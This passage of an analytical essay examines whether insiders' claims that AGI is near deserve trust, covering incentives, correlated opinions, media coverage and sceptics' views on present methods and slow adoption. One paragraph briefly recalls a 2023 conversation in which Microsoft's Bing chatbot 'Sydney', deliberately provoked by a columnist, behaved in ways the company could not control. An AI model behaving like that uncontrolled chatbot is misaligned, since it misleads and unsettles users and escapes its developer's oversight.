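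Companies and government may not be independent sources. Marcus thinks the industry has persuaded many officials who lack the technical knowledge to question it. Buchanan may have had better grounds, but the passage Marcus quotes from him is about drawing "the lines on the graph", which anyone can do with published data. Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI* reports that Buchanan, who thinks transformative AI will probably arrive before the end of the decade, had been trying to convince journalists and policymakers to take the possibility seriously. If an engineer, an official and a columnist all say that AGI is near, the official and the columnist may be repeating the engineer's opinion.

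### "What did Ilya see?"

The most famous appeal to private evidence is a meme from November 2023, just after Ilya Sutskever and the rest of OpenAI's board had dismissed Sam Altman. *Elon Musk warns ‘something scared’ OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever* (Mollman, 2023) reports that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who ridicules people who fear AI, asked on X, "what did Ilya see?" Elon Musk replied that something had scared Sutskever enough to make him want to fire Altman. Earlier that day, news had come out that several OpenAI researchers had written to the board about a new AI they thought could threaten humanity. OpenAI then acknowledged to its staff a project called Q* (pronounced "Q-star"), which could reportedly ace basic mathematical tests. These reports made it easy to conclude that Sutskever had seen AGI, or something close to it.

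Sutskever later testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), he said he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year before the vote. At the board's request, he had prepared a 52-page document with evidence of Altman's dishonesty. AGI was part of his reasoning, because he thought Altman's conduct was bad for any "grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI. But he had been considering the removal since 2022, so a sudden discovery in late 2023 can't explain the plan.

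The board had given much the same reason at the time. Slashdot's *Why Sam Altman Was Booted From OpenAI, According To New Testimony* quotes its complaint that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Many people preferred a more exciting explanation, even though this one was roughly right and had been public from the start.

Q* was a real project, though, and by most accounts it led to o1, the first of OpenAI's "reasoning" models, which the company released in preview in September 2024. The researchers had seen an important advance about ten months before everyone else, but they had been far too alarmed by it, since o1 didn't threaten humanity.

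### How far ahead insiders can see

People inside the companies see new models and results before the public does. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before releasing it. When METR examined Anthropic's research in 2026, the evidence included scores from three models that the public couldn't use. Employees also know which training runs have failed and how much computing power the next one will have.

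This advantage is usually a matter of months. An employee who has tried the next model knows a lot about what customers will be able to do next year, but has little private evidence about 2031. Private evidence also soon becomes public. People outside the labs have since used the models that Klein's sources had seen by March 2025, or better ones. These models were very capable, which counts in the sources' favour, but that isn't enough to establish whether AGI would arrive within the two to three years that Klein mentioned, a period that ends between March 2027 and March 2028.

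Access to a system also doesn't guarantee good judgement about it. Anthropic's staff estimated that the company's best internal model made them about twelve times as productive. They had used the model for their own work, but METR still treated their estimates as very weak evidence.

Will Douglas Heaven complains in his MIT Technology Review feature that when researchers mention AGI as a given, "it's like they know something I don't", but none of them has ever been able to tell him what it is. Some may have signed confidentiality agreements, and others may have only a strong impression from working with the models every day. An outsider can't tell these cases apart, so a hint deserves much less weight than a result. METR's examination of Anthropic is more useful than a hint, even with its redactions, because an outside organisation looked at private evidence and published its conclusions.

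### What insiders gain by saying it

A senior executive at an AI company told MIT Technology Review that AGI always needs to be six months to a year away. The executive said that if it were any further off, the company couldn't recruit people from Jane Street, a trading firm that pays mathematicians and programmers extremely well, and if it were almost here, "then what's the point?"

This is one anonymous remark, and it may have been partly a joke. But if a company would give the same date whatever its researchers had found, nobody could learn anything about AGI from the date.

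Fundraising creates a similar incentive. *Against credulous AI hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that model releases and the documents that accompany them should be read as advertising to customers and investors. Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?* quotes James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities, who says that "the loudest prophets of superintelligence" are the people building it. Individuals also have a lot of money at stake. Sutskever testified that his share of OpenAI was worth about $7 billion in May 2026, up from about $5 billion six months earlier, although he had left to start another company.

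None of this shows that insiders are lying. People can talk themselves into believing what benefits them, and a company can mislead the public even if every employee is honest. Suppose a company's thousand employees disagree widely about when AGI will arrive, and the ten most excited give all the interviews. Even if all ten say what they think, the public will get a very poor idea of what the employees as a whole believe.

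### Fifty people who amount to two

Some of the agreement inside AI companies existed before anyone saw private evidence. In Sun's *media training (ft. kevin roose)*, Kevin Roose, the *New York Times* technology columnist, says that many people in the field grew up reading the futurist Ray Kurzweil and LessWrong, a forum popular with rationalists, and went into AI because it had captured their imaginations. The field may therefore select for people who think about their work in grand terms.

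An example with invented numbers shows how strong this effect can be. Of 10,000 computer science graduates, 1,000 expect AGI soon. Half of those 1,000 go to work for AI companies, as do 2% of the other 9,000. The companies have then hired 500 believers and 180 others, so even before the new staff see any confidential information, nearly three-quarters of them expect AGI soon, compared with a tenth of all the graduates.

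People who work on AGI are probably less self-selected for believing it is near than they used to be. Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term AGI, told Heaven that people of his generation had to be very stubborn to work on it, whereas now it is almost "what your grandma tells you to do to get a job". If someone joined for the salary and later came to expect AGI soon, their belief is better evidence than that of someone who arrived with it. But their colleagues may have influenced them more than the models did. Jasmine Sun, who is helping Roose with a book about the race to build AGI, has friends who drifted into AI from other interests and now can't think about anything else. Roose sees something "very affirming" in staking part of one's identity on a once-fringe belief, among other people who have done the same.

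The companies also share some intellectual influences. Heaven reports that many engineers at the leading companies grew up reading Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is credited with introducing DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, an early investor in the company. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI". Yudkowsky expects AGI to be a catastrophe and Altman runs a company trying to build it, but they can still share assumptions about how soon it could happen.

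Statisticians have a formula for how much a group's agreement is worth when its members tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose *n* people estimate the date of AGI. Each person's error has variance *σ*², and any two people's errors have correlation *r*. The variance of the error in their average is:

*σ*² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

If *m* people made their estimates independently, the variance would be *σ*² / *m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent people who would be as informative as the group:

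*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

For fifty people whose errors correlate at 0.5, this is 50 / 25.5, or about two.

| Correlation between errors | 10 people are worth | 50 people are worth | 1,000 people are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If the errors in people's forecasts have a correlation of *r*, a group of any size gives no more information than 1/*r* independent people. If each person's date is typically wrong by ten years, the average of fifty independent estimates will typically be wrong by about 1.4 years. With a correlation of 0.5, it will typically be wrong by about seven. Asking another 950 people from the same group would hardly help, but adding one equally good forecaster whose errors were independent of the group's would increase the information by half.

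Nobody has measured this correlation among AI researchers, so 0.5 is only an illustration. The formula also concerns errors, and people can agree without being wrong. If fifty people read the same accurate thermometer, they will all give the right temperature, but the last forty-nine readings add nothing to the first. Insiders may also agree because they have all seen the same impressive results. An outsider should then take those results seriously, but count them once. The same goes for sceptics who learned their objections from the same few critics.

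### People with less to gain

Believers can reply that some of the people who warn about AGI lose money by doing so. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly as AGI approached. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI later dropped its threat to take the equity, but he didn't know that it would. People seldom give up that much money for a marketing slogan, so his refusal is strong evidence that he was sincere. It is much weaker evidence that he was right, because people also make great sacrifices for mistaken beliefs.

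Believers also point to academics. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He had thought that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but now thought it might take 5 to 20. Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal who shared the award, gave a similar range that year. Both were already famous for their work on the technology they were warning about, so they didn't need the publicity.

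This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that talk of AGI is just salesmanship. But neither man was reporting a secret result from inside a laboratory, so it supports the conclusion in a different way from insider testimony. Their range also ran from 2028 to 2043, which is compatible with what Klein's sources told him but doesn't justify confidence in it. Hinton is also not entirely independent of the insiders, because he supervised Sutskever's doctorate. The third winner of the award, Yann LeCun, doubts that language models will ever lead to human-level intelligence.

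AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* counters that the people who talk most about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. That may be true, since a warning that a product could end the world is also a claim that the product is powerful. But a warning can be good for business and still be sincere, or even correct.

### The columnist's confession

Most people hear from insiders only through writers and broadcasters, whose presentation affects how convincing the message is. In March 2025, the same month as Klein's interview, Roose (2025) set out his view in *Powerful A.I. Is Coming. We're Not Ready*, using a series of statements that each open with "I believe". He believed that AI had started to surpass humans in several domains, including mathematics and medical diagnosis, and that at least one company would claim to have created AGI, probably in 2026 or 2027.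 He expected people to then argue about whether it was "real" AGI, but thought this mostly wouldn't matter, because humans would be losing their monopoly on human-level intelligence either way.

The second statement predicts what companies will announce, which is much easier to get right than predicting what they will build. The third makes the column harder to refute, because Roose has said in advance that disputes over the definition won't matter much. He offers the end of the human monopoly as a substitute for the definition, but it is at least as vague.

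He gives three reasons for his view: the people closest to the technology are alarmed, the models keep getting better, and preparing too much is safer than preparing too little. The first is the argument from testimony and has all the same weaknesses. The second is a short version of the argument from trends. The third doesn't require AGI to be near. A homeowner insures against fire without expecting one, and a government could likewise train some officials to test AI models even if it thought AGI unlikely before 2040.

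The "better safe than sorry" argument only works when the preparations are cheap or would be useful anyway. Marcus points out that the policies Klein and Buchanan discussed included export controls on chips and huge building projects that would harm the environment. He thinks these make sense only if AGI is close and language models will lead to it. To justify expensive measures, governments also need an estimate of how likely AGI is.

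Roose writes that he has "come to believe" all this, and Klein also changed his mind. Two years before the Buchanan interview, Klein had called much of what language models wrote "surprisingly hollow", as Marcus recalls with regret. A change of mind is more persuasive than a lifelong opinion, and often deserves to be, because something had to overcome the person's earlier doubts. The models had improved enormously between 2023 and 2025. But readers see a biased sample, because a columnist who tries a new model and remains unconvinced has little to write about, and an engineer who gradually loses interest in AGI is unlikely to publish an essay about it.

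### The viral warning

Matt Shumer's essay "Something Big Is Happening" drew tens of millions of views within days of its publication in February 2026. TBPN Digest's *Matt Shumer on his 50M-view AI essay* (2026) reports that he wrote it over Super Bowl weekend to explain AI to his parents, because he couldn't find anything both accurate and easy to follow. Shumer opens the shorter *Fortune* version, *Something big is happening in AI* (2026), by asking readers to think back to February 2020, when a few people were talking about a virus overseas and anyone stockpiling toilet paper seemed odd. About three weeks later, he writes, everything had changed. He thinks AI is now at the same stage, with something "much, much bigger than Covid" on the way.

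The comparison is powerful because readers know how 2020 turned out, and can easily see the people who dismiss Shumer as like those who dismissed the virus. But for every warning like the one in early 2020, many others came to nothing and were mostly forgotten. To judge whether AI in 2026 was like the virus in February 2020, a reader would need evidence about AI, which the comparison doesn't provide.

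Pavón objects in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay* that a virus spreads whatever institutions do, whereas AI has to get through markets, regulation, procurement and liability rules. This is a strong objection to expecting sudden change, but it doesn't address Shumer's claims about what AI can do. Shumer also allows that disruption will "take some time to ripple through the economy".

His evidence for those claims comes mostly from his own work. He says he describes an app in plain English, leaves his computer for four hours, and returns to find tens of thousands of lines of finished code. By then the AI has also opened the app, clicked the buttons and fixed problems it found. When he tests the result, it is "usually perfect". He also describes a managing partner at a large law firm who spends hours a day with AI and expects it to be able to do most of his job before long. Shumer concludes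 that people in technology are reporting what has already happened to them, not making predictions, and he tells readers "you're next".

That last step *is* a prediction. A lawyer's work differs from a programmer's in ways that matter here, since a programmer can run a program to see whether it works, while a bad clause in a contract may go unnoticed for years. Shumer is equally bold about the pace of progress, writing that if AI "even kind of works" for a task today, readers can be almost certain that it will do the task near perfectly in six months. OpenAI's own agents offer a rough check, since they improved very fast between March and October 2026 but in October still failed at more than half of two- to four-hour research tasks.

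Shumer also tells readers that he has been giving them the "polite, cocktail-party version", because the honest version makes him sound as though he has lost his mind. He writes that he and others in the industry are "close enough to feel the ground shake first". This implies that he is sharing private knowledge, but nearly everything he describes came from models that anyone could use for $20 a month. He says so himself, and urges readers to spend an hour a day trying AI on their own work. This advice is the best part of the essay, because readers who follow it don't have to take Shumer's word for what AI can do.

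He is less generous to people who disagree. Anyone who still thinks progress is stalling, he writes, either hasn't used current models, has an incentive to play them down, or is judging by what AI could do in 2024. He doesn't consider that someone might use the latest models every day and still doubt him. He also doesn't discuss his own incentives, although he discloses that he runs an AI company and invests in others. TBPN Digest mentions Etched and AgentRelay among his investments.

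Critics mostly attacked the essay's tone and its lack of data. Marcus, in *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*, called it "weaponized hype" in the style of old direct-marketing campaigns and objected that it gave no figures on reliability. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI, but that’s the only thing*, agreed that AI can complete long and complex tasks at record speed but thought Shumer's tone and his other conclusions irresponsible. Brown, in *AI Industry’s Big Flaw*, read the essay as a rallying cry for people who don't know "a Claude from a Codex", and complained in his headline that nobody in the industry can speak to them. Shumer's readers did need a plain account of what AI could do, but he mixed his with a forecast that his evidence couldn't support.

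### The long interview

Klein and Buchanan spent most of their podcast conversation on what governments should do about near-term AGI. Marcus complains that they, and Klein in particular, mostly took AGI's arrival for granted and never considered the evidence against it. Neither mentioned reports that OpenAI's Orion model, which was supposed to become GPT-5, was late and disappointing, and that the company released it as GPT-4.5. They also did not mention that Microsoft's chief executive had acknowledged how little AI had so far added to GDP, or that most of the United States still had no driverless cars after a decade of promises.

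Parts of Marcus's own case have held up better than others. In the same article he wrote that AI was a "long, long, long way" from the originality of top scientists. Eighteen months later GPT-6 Astra could solve nearly all of a set of research-level mathematics problems, though solving problems posed by others takes less originality than thinking of new ones. But listeners in March 2025 couldn't have known that, and they deserved to hear that the evidence at the time was mixed. Klein instead suggested that anyone who had been telling themselves AGI wasn't coming should question that belief, which treats doubt as a kind of self-deception.

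An interviewer can't cross-examine a guest about results that nobody else has seen. Technical language can add to the guest's authority. Roose told Sun that he listens to every episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, where AI researchers talk at length. He used to understand about half of what they said and now understands about 80%, and he enjoys working out the rest. He thinks journalists should "talk up" to their audiences. Sun added that people love to feel they are in on a secret. A listener who works that hard to follow a conversation may feel like an insider without having checked any of the claims.

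However, long interviews also give guests room to express doubts that would not fit in a headline. Sutskever expressed his doubts about current models in his interview with Patel. When Klein spoke of the most transformative technology in history arriving within two to three years, Buchanan replied that "there should be an intellectual humility here". Marcus took this as a gentle correction of Klein's timeline. Klein emailed him to say that Buchanan may have meant uncertainty about what to do more than about timing, and Marcus accepted that Klein could be right.

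### Complaints about the coverage, and the writers' answers

Max Read, a journalist who writes a newsletter about technology, told CJR in April 2025 that he hoped to leave the concept of AGI "in the rearview mirror". He argued that the term has no agreed, measurable meaning, and that it makes readers imagine a single moment of arrival when companies are developing and deploying AI all the time. He also said it helps the companies raise money. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft at the time allowed it to break away once its board declared AGI, he pointed out, so a journalist who treated AGI as real and imminent was doing Altman a favour. He said reporters can call AI powerful without asking readers whether they are feeling the AGI, and that those who do ask "become part of the industry".

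Read also rejected the idea that journalists were underestimating AI. He said that the most prominent technology columnists at the biggest American newspapers were plainly not sceptics, and that a writer like Roose might think otherwise because angry replies fill his social media. Marcus made a similar point about politics. When Ethan Mollick suggested that leaders weren't taking near-term AGI seriously, Marcus listed people who were, from Buchanan to Musk, who was then advising Donald Trump. By 2025 people were listening to believers in near-term AGI, though believers often say that nobody will.

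As an alternative, Read suggested thinking of language models as something like the next printing press, a new way to store human knowledge and ask questions of it. That view was easier to accept in April 2025 than it is now that AI agents can complete hours of research on their own. His request for clarity is still reasonable, and writers who think AGI is near can meet it by saying which abilities they expect, by what dates, and which of their claims they have only heard from people with a financial stake in the result.

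Read conceded to Klein and Roose that people in the industry do talk about AGI, so reporters who quote them can hardly avoid the word. Roose sees his job as bringing conversations from an insular world to a wider audience. He is wary of sceptics who dismiss believers as irrational or religious, and would rather find out what attracts people to AI. Casey Newton, who presents a podcast with Roose, went further and argued that people who play down what AI can do put themselves at risk. In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, Marcus thought some of Newton's essay was "dead-on" but most of it badly thought out. He complained that Newton had published it two hours after receiving his notes.

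Roose told Sun that accurate information is essential but "what matters is moving people", and that the best way to do so is to tell a story through one person. He accepted that this can mean choosing edge cases. His most famous article is a transcript of a two-hour conversation in 2023 with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney. He deliberately provoked it, and wrote the accompanying column in 45 minutes after his editors saw the transcript and insisted on publishing it. The conversation was real, and readers learned from it that a large company had released a chatbot it couldn't control. But a vivid case like this shows only what a system sometimes does. Readers need drier evidence, which Roose thinks leaves people unmoved, to judge how often the system does it or when AGI will arrive.

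Read ended by challenging any prominent writer who thinks AI will transform the world to explain why that is true when the same promises about cryptocurrency weren't. Part of the answer is that cryptocurrency's promises depended on millions of other people adopting it, whereas one person can check right away whether an AI agent has fixed a bug. That is a good reason to think the technology works, but it doesn't show that AGI is near. A writer who repeated insiders' promises about cryptocurrency should still explain what they now do differently when an insider tells them something huge is about to happen.

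## What sceptics hold instead

Klein's listeners heard little of the case against near-term AGI. It is a hard case to summarise, because sceptics don't share a single view. They make at least four claims:

- Present methods won't lead to AGI.
- AI may become very powerful, but it will change society slowly.
- AGI is an unsound concept, because intelligence isn't a single quantity.
- AGI may be possible soon, but planning around it is a mistake.

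A person can hold any of these without the others. Yann LeCun thinks that language models are a dead end, yet in 2024 he wrote that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and noted that this was close to Altman's estimate. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects AI to take decades to transform the economy, but he told a machine-learning conference in July 2026, "We're not AI skeptics." Someone else might think AGI is a muddled idea and still expect AI to put most translators out of work. A new result can therefore refute one sceptic's view without affecting another's.

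### Whether present methods lead to AGI

LeCun, who now works at the start-up AMI Labs, thinks that language models learn from the wrong material. A model that predicts the next word can absorb an enormous amount of what people have written, but a toddler who cannot yet read already knows that a dropped cup will fall. LeCun wants an AI system to have a *world model*, which predicts how the system's actions would change a situation. An encoder turns what the system observes into a compact description. A predictor estimates how each possible action would change this description, and a planner searches for the sequence of actions whose predicted result is closest to the goal. The predictor can ignore most details, just as a person can cross a road without forecasting how every leaf will move.

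V-JEPA 2, which LeCun's team at Meta released in 2025, is an early example of a world model. It learned from more than a million hours of video. After training on about 62 hours of robot recordings as well, it could direct a robot arm to pick up and move objects in laboratories that were not in its training data. The result is promising but a long way from AGI, and world models are still more of a research programme than a working alternative to language models.

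In May 2026 LeCun suggested that current language models aren't intelligent at all. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, LeCun thinks intelligence shows in solving new problems without prior training, not in accumulated knowledge or skill.

He has also long argued that language models can't do long pieces of work because their mistakes accumulate. If a model has a chance *e* of going fatally wrong at each step, and the mistakes are independent, its chance of completing *n* steps is:

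(1 − *e*)^*n*

If a model makes an error in one of every thousand steps and never corrects any, it would complete 1,000 steps about 37% of the time and 10,000 steps about once in 22,000 attempts. But a coding agent runs its program and tries again if the program fails. If it corrects 95% of its mistakes, it would complete 10,000 steps about 61% of the time.

Gary Marcus's main objection is that neural networks are poor at abstraction. In the 1990s he trained simple networks to repeat any binary number they received, but showed them only even numbers, which all end in 0. When he then gave them an odd number, they changed its last digit to 0. They had learned something that held only for the examples, whereas a person would have worked out the rule "repeat what you see". In the Royal Society lecture that R&D World reports, Marcus said he had written about this problem in 1998 and that systems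 still have it.

He proposes hybrid systems, in which neural networks work alongside programs that follow explicit rules, because he thinks different parts of the mind operate in different ways. His favourite AI is AlphaFold 3, which only predicts the structure of biological molecules. He also said in the lecture that scaling (improving models by adding data and computing power) was an empirical trend like Moore's law, which "ran out", and he cited Meta's Llama 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 as disappointments.

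Marcus was pleased to gain an ally in Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who wrote to him, "You were never alone, Gary." In "The Bitter Lesson", a favourite essay of those who believe in scaling, Sutton argued that general methods which use more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. But the two criticise language models for different reasons. Marcus thinks the models have too little built-in structure, while Sutton thinks they depend too much on imitating people and wants systems that learn from their own experience.

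François Chollet, an AI researcher who co-founded ARC Prize, has a more precise objection. In his 2019 paper "On the Measure of Intelligence" he distinguished having a skill from being able to acquire one. A simplified version of his definition is:

intelligence ≈ average over many tasks of [difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)]

If two systems reach the same standard at an unfamiliar card game, one after 20 games and the other after 200,000, an ordinary test would give them equal scores, but on Chollet's definition the first is far more intelligent. He designed the original ARC puzzles so that a solver must infer each rule from a few examples.

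### How the objection to present methods has fared

Chollet has changed his mind the most. In late 2024 he accepted that OpenAI's o3 could adapt to unfamiliar tasks. In 2025 he told Dwarkesh Patel that he had cut his estimate of the time until AGI from about ten years to about five. His timeline is close to that of people who believe AGI is near, though he still thinks new ideas are needed.

GPT-6 Astra disproved a strict version of Chollet's objection, that language models can't cope with novelty, by working out the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 without instructions. His question about efficiency remains open, because his definition judges efficiency partly by how much experience a system needed, and outsiders don't know how many similar games OpenAI had used in training. Chollet has also suggested a standard that no single benchmark can test: AGI will have arrived when people can no longer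 invent tasks that are easy for ordinary humans but hard for AI.

LeCun's argument about accumulating mistakes now looks wrong for work that a computer can check. No system could have produced a formal proof as long as that of the Riemann hypothesis without recovering from errors, which it can do because a proof checker rejects invalid steps and the model can try others. The argument still has some force for work without such a checker. His claim that current models aren't intelligent is harder to test. A model that proves an open conjecture has solved a new problem, but it trained on a great deal of mathematics first. All mathematicians have done the same, so whether the proof counts depends on what "without any prior training" means.

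Marcus was wrong to suggest in late 2025 that progress was fading, at least for tasks that a computer can check. METR found in November 2026 that growth on those tasks was still exponential. But he was right that reliability would remain a problem, since Fable 5.2 failed on most of the jobs in the Remote Labor Index a year after his lecture.

It is also unclear which methods count as "present". Marcus argued in 2025 that models which write and run code are already hybrids of the kind he recommends. Believers regard the same systems as language models with useful tools. If such a system became AGI, both sides could claim to have been right. The objection is testable only if the sceptic says beforehand whether reinforcement learning, code execution and proof checkers count as present methods.

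Some people building the systems accept part of the objection. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, said in May that he would probably have called today's models AGI if someone had shown them to him seven years earlier. He thought they still lacked the ability to learn from experience and to produce real breakthroughs. AI results in mathematics over the following months make the second gap look much smaller.

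Patel agrees about the missing ability to learn, and until recently he expected slower progress because of it. By November 2026 he had concluded that it might not delay superintelligence for long. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) says that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away, but he now expects it by 2030 and thinks it could plausibly come in 2027. He had watched AI improve in areas where results are easy to verify, and he thinks AI research is one of them. On this view, present methods need not lead directly to AGI, because they could automate the research that finds better ones.

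Patel (2026) hasn't accepted everything that believers say. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he still calls it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work.

Sceptics answer that the research loop is too weak. Ramez Naam, whose criticism of benchmarks also bears on the trend argument, estimated in September that AI's contribution to its own improvement would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In the simplest model of such a loop, each unit of progress helps AI to produce *r* further units, and the total is:

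1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1 / (1 − *r*), if *r* is less than 1

The loop sustains itself when *r* reaches 1. If the feedback is 5 to 10 times too weak for that, *r* is between 0.1 and 0.2, and the feedback adds only 11% to 25% to the progress that would have happened without it. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam warns that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

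He was writing before METR estimated that AI had caused most of a doubling in Anthropic's pace. That estimate suggests a stronger loop than his figures do. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, is wary of it, noting that Anthropic commissioned the report and was about to sell shares to the public. These are good reasons to want a second estimate, but they don't show that METR's figure is too high.

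### Invention, products, adoption and adaptation

Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor could accept everything Patel says about AI research and still expect slow change. They set out their view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that people and institutions will decide how AI is used, and that it will take decades to transform the economy, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. The word doesn't imply that AI is trivial, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too.

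Sceptics divide the process into stages. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, the text of his July conference talk, Narayanan (2026) describes four and applies them to software.

| Stage | Electricity | Software | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New methods | electromagnetism, alternating current | language models | computing power; researchers crowding around the same ideas |
| Products | electrical appliances | coding agents | costly errors; knowledge that nobody has written down |
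| Early adoption | electric motors in place of steam engines | casual "vibe coding", then more disciplined use of agents | the time people need to change their habits |
| Adaptation | factories redesigned around the production line | perhaps a separate program for every person or team | training, hiring, management and law |

Their main evidence is how factories adopted electricity. Owners at first replaced their steam engines with electric power and kept everything else, which saved them little. The large gains came when they realised power could go wherever they needed it and rearranged the building around the flow of work. This took about 40 years. Narayanan doubts that AI can be a "drop-in replacement" for a worker for the same reason.

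Self-driving cars are a more recent case. DeepMind's program AlphaZero could learn chess in hours by playing against itself because losing a game harms no one. Driving software also improves with practice, but a crash can kill someone, so developers had to expand testing in small steps over more than two decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays wherever AI has to learn from mistakes with serious consequences or from experiments on people, such as drug trials.

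In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan explains to Mounk why programmers still have jobs when AI writes most of the code. He says that roughly a third of software work is deciding what to build, a third is writing and fixing code, and a third is delivering the result, which includes checking it, maintaining it and being accountable for it. If AI did the coding instantly and changed nothing else, a project would still take two-thirds as long, so it would go only 1.5 times as fast. To make it ten times as fast, AI would also have to remove most of the deciding and delivering. Narayanan says that this work has instead grown to fill the time saved, and that the number of employed software engineers is still rising.

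Yascha Mounk replied that this may be true only of the technology of 2026. Within ten years, AI might learn to choose worthwhile problems and test its own work, and new companies could organise their work around AI from the start, with no old habits to change. He agrees with Narayanan that the transformation will take decades, but suspects it will go much further than Narayanan thinks.

### What firms were doing in late 2026

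According to the original essay, 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but most used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The essay's estimate of the resulting gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which assumes that an hour of work with AI produced about 25% more than an hour without it (0.125 / 0.5). Even if AI had doubled output per hour in 3.5% of working hours, total output would have risen by only 3.5%.

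Large firms still used AI unevenly two years later. In November 2026 the economist Samuel Hammond estimated that about half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, had adopted AI, and said spending was very low. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who now works for OpenAI, said he occasionally came across Fortune 100 firms that hadn't adopted coding agents. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #193* quotes both. It also quotes the head of a freight company who had heard from a large European logistics firm that German works councils prevented it from using AI.

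These remarks on social media aren't a survey, but Hammond and Ball have no obvious wish to make AI look unimportant. The contrast with researchers inside OpenAI is sharp. The historian of technology Lee Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, finds the way people are adopting generative AI so ordinary that it is boring.

But low use today doesn't show that the rest of the process will take decades. Hammond and Ball both call adoption "early", which suggests they expect much more of it. Adoption by half of the Fortune 500 within four years of ChatGPT's release could be the start of a rapid spread or of a long period of shallow use. An observer using Narayanan and Kapoor's stages would look for firms that reorganise their work. The same newsletter mentions a plan at Cisco for two people to rewrite 98% of the company's legacy code within two years. If projects like that succeed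 in many industries, the pace implied by the electricity comparison will look much too slow.

### Is electricity the right comparison?

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, an Effective Altruism post, accepts much of this about institutions. It says Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035. But it argues that slow adoption reflects the adopters and implies little about the technology or about the world in fifty years. It also proposes search engines, social media and smartphones as better comparisons, since these took off in years. AI may also belong to no earlier category, since technologies like electricity never did people's thinking for them.

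Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep finding work even as AI automates what they do today. Once a machine can do a task, the price of that task falls, and people move to tasks that are still scarce. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) replies that this holds only if some valuable tasks stay beyond AI, and that nobody has explained why any should. Companies can pay people to record themselves doing a job and train the next model on the recordings. This gives believers a plausible account of how AI could learn the remaining tasks, but recordings capture the visible parts of a job best, and Narayanan argues that much of the value lies in judgement and accountability.

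Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told economists and bankers at the International Monetary Fund's October meeting in Bangkok to expect significant, rapid change. In *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) says the year's main trend was AI starting to work at the frontier of science, sometimes autonomously, and describes this as the early stages of the singularity. His evidence is about what AI can do in research, and those abilities would have to spread into industry before they refuted a claim about the economy.

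Narayanan and Kapoor made two predictions that don't depend on institutions. They wrote that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading others to act against their own interests, because human performance is already close to the limit in both. The forecasting prediction now looks doubtful. Scott Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, reports meeting people who say their AI systems make large profits on the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket, and he believes them. One also claimed to be beating the stock market by 25%. But people who lose money are less likely to mention it, and making a trading profit isn't quite the same as beating a team of trained forecasters on elections. A public contest with the questions fixed in advance would be much better evidence.

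The prediction about persuasion is harder to refute than it seems. Narayanan and Kapoor don't count persuading someone to give a £20 bonus to charity, because people often give to charity anyway. And researchers could hardly persuade participants to do something that really harmed them and still call the experiment ethical.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) have also described their thesis in terms that make it difficult to disprove. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they write that readers who moved towards their view after GPT-5's disappointing launch may have misunderstood it, since it never depended on models being weak. They say its core is a causal account of how technology affects society, not a particular set of impacts, and they call it "a very weak claim". But a claim that weak can't support a confident forecast that AI's effects will take decades to unfold. The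 forecast also has to assume that AI will spread about as fast as earlier technologies did.

Narayanan's position has shifted slightly since then. The 2025 essay said its argument would apply even if methods improved arbitrarily fast. In his 2026 talk, he said the framework was correct "unless and until" there was a discontinuity, such as one from recursive self-improvement. He added that no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work, so he was making an exception in principle more than changing his forecast.

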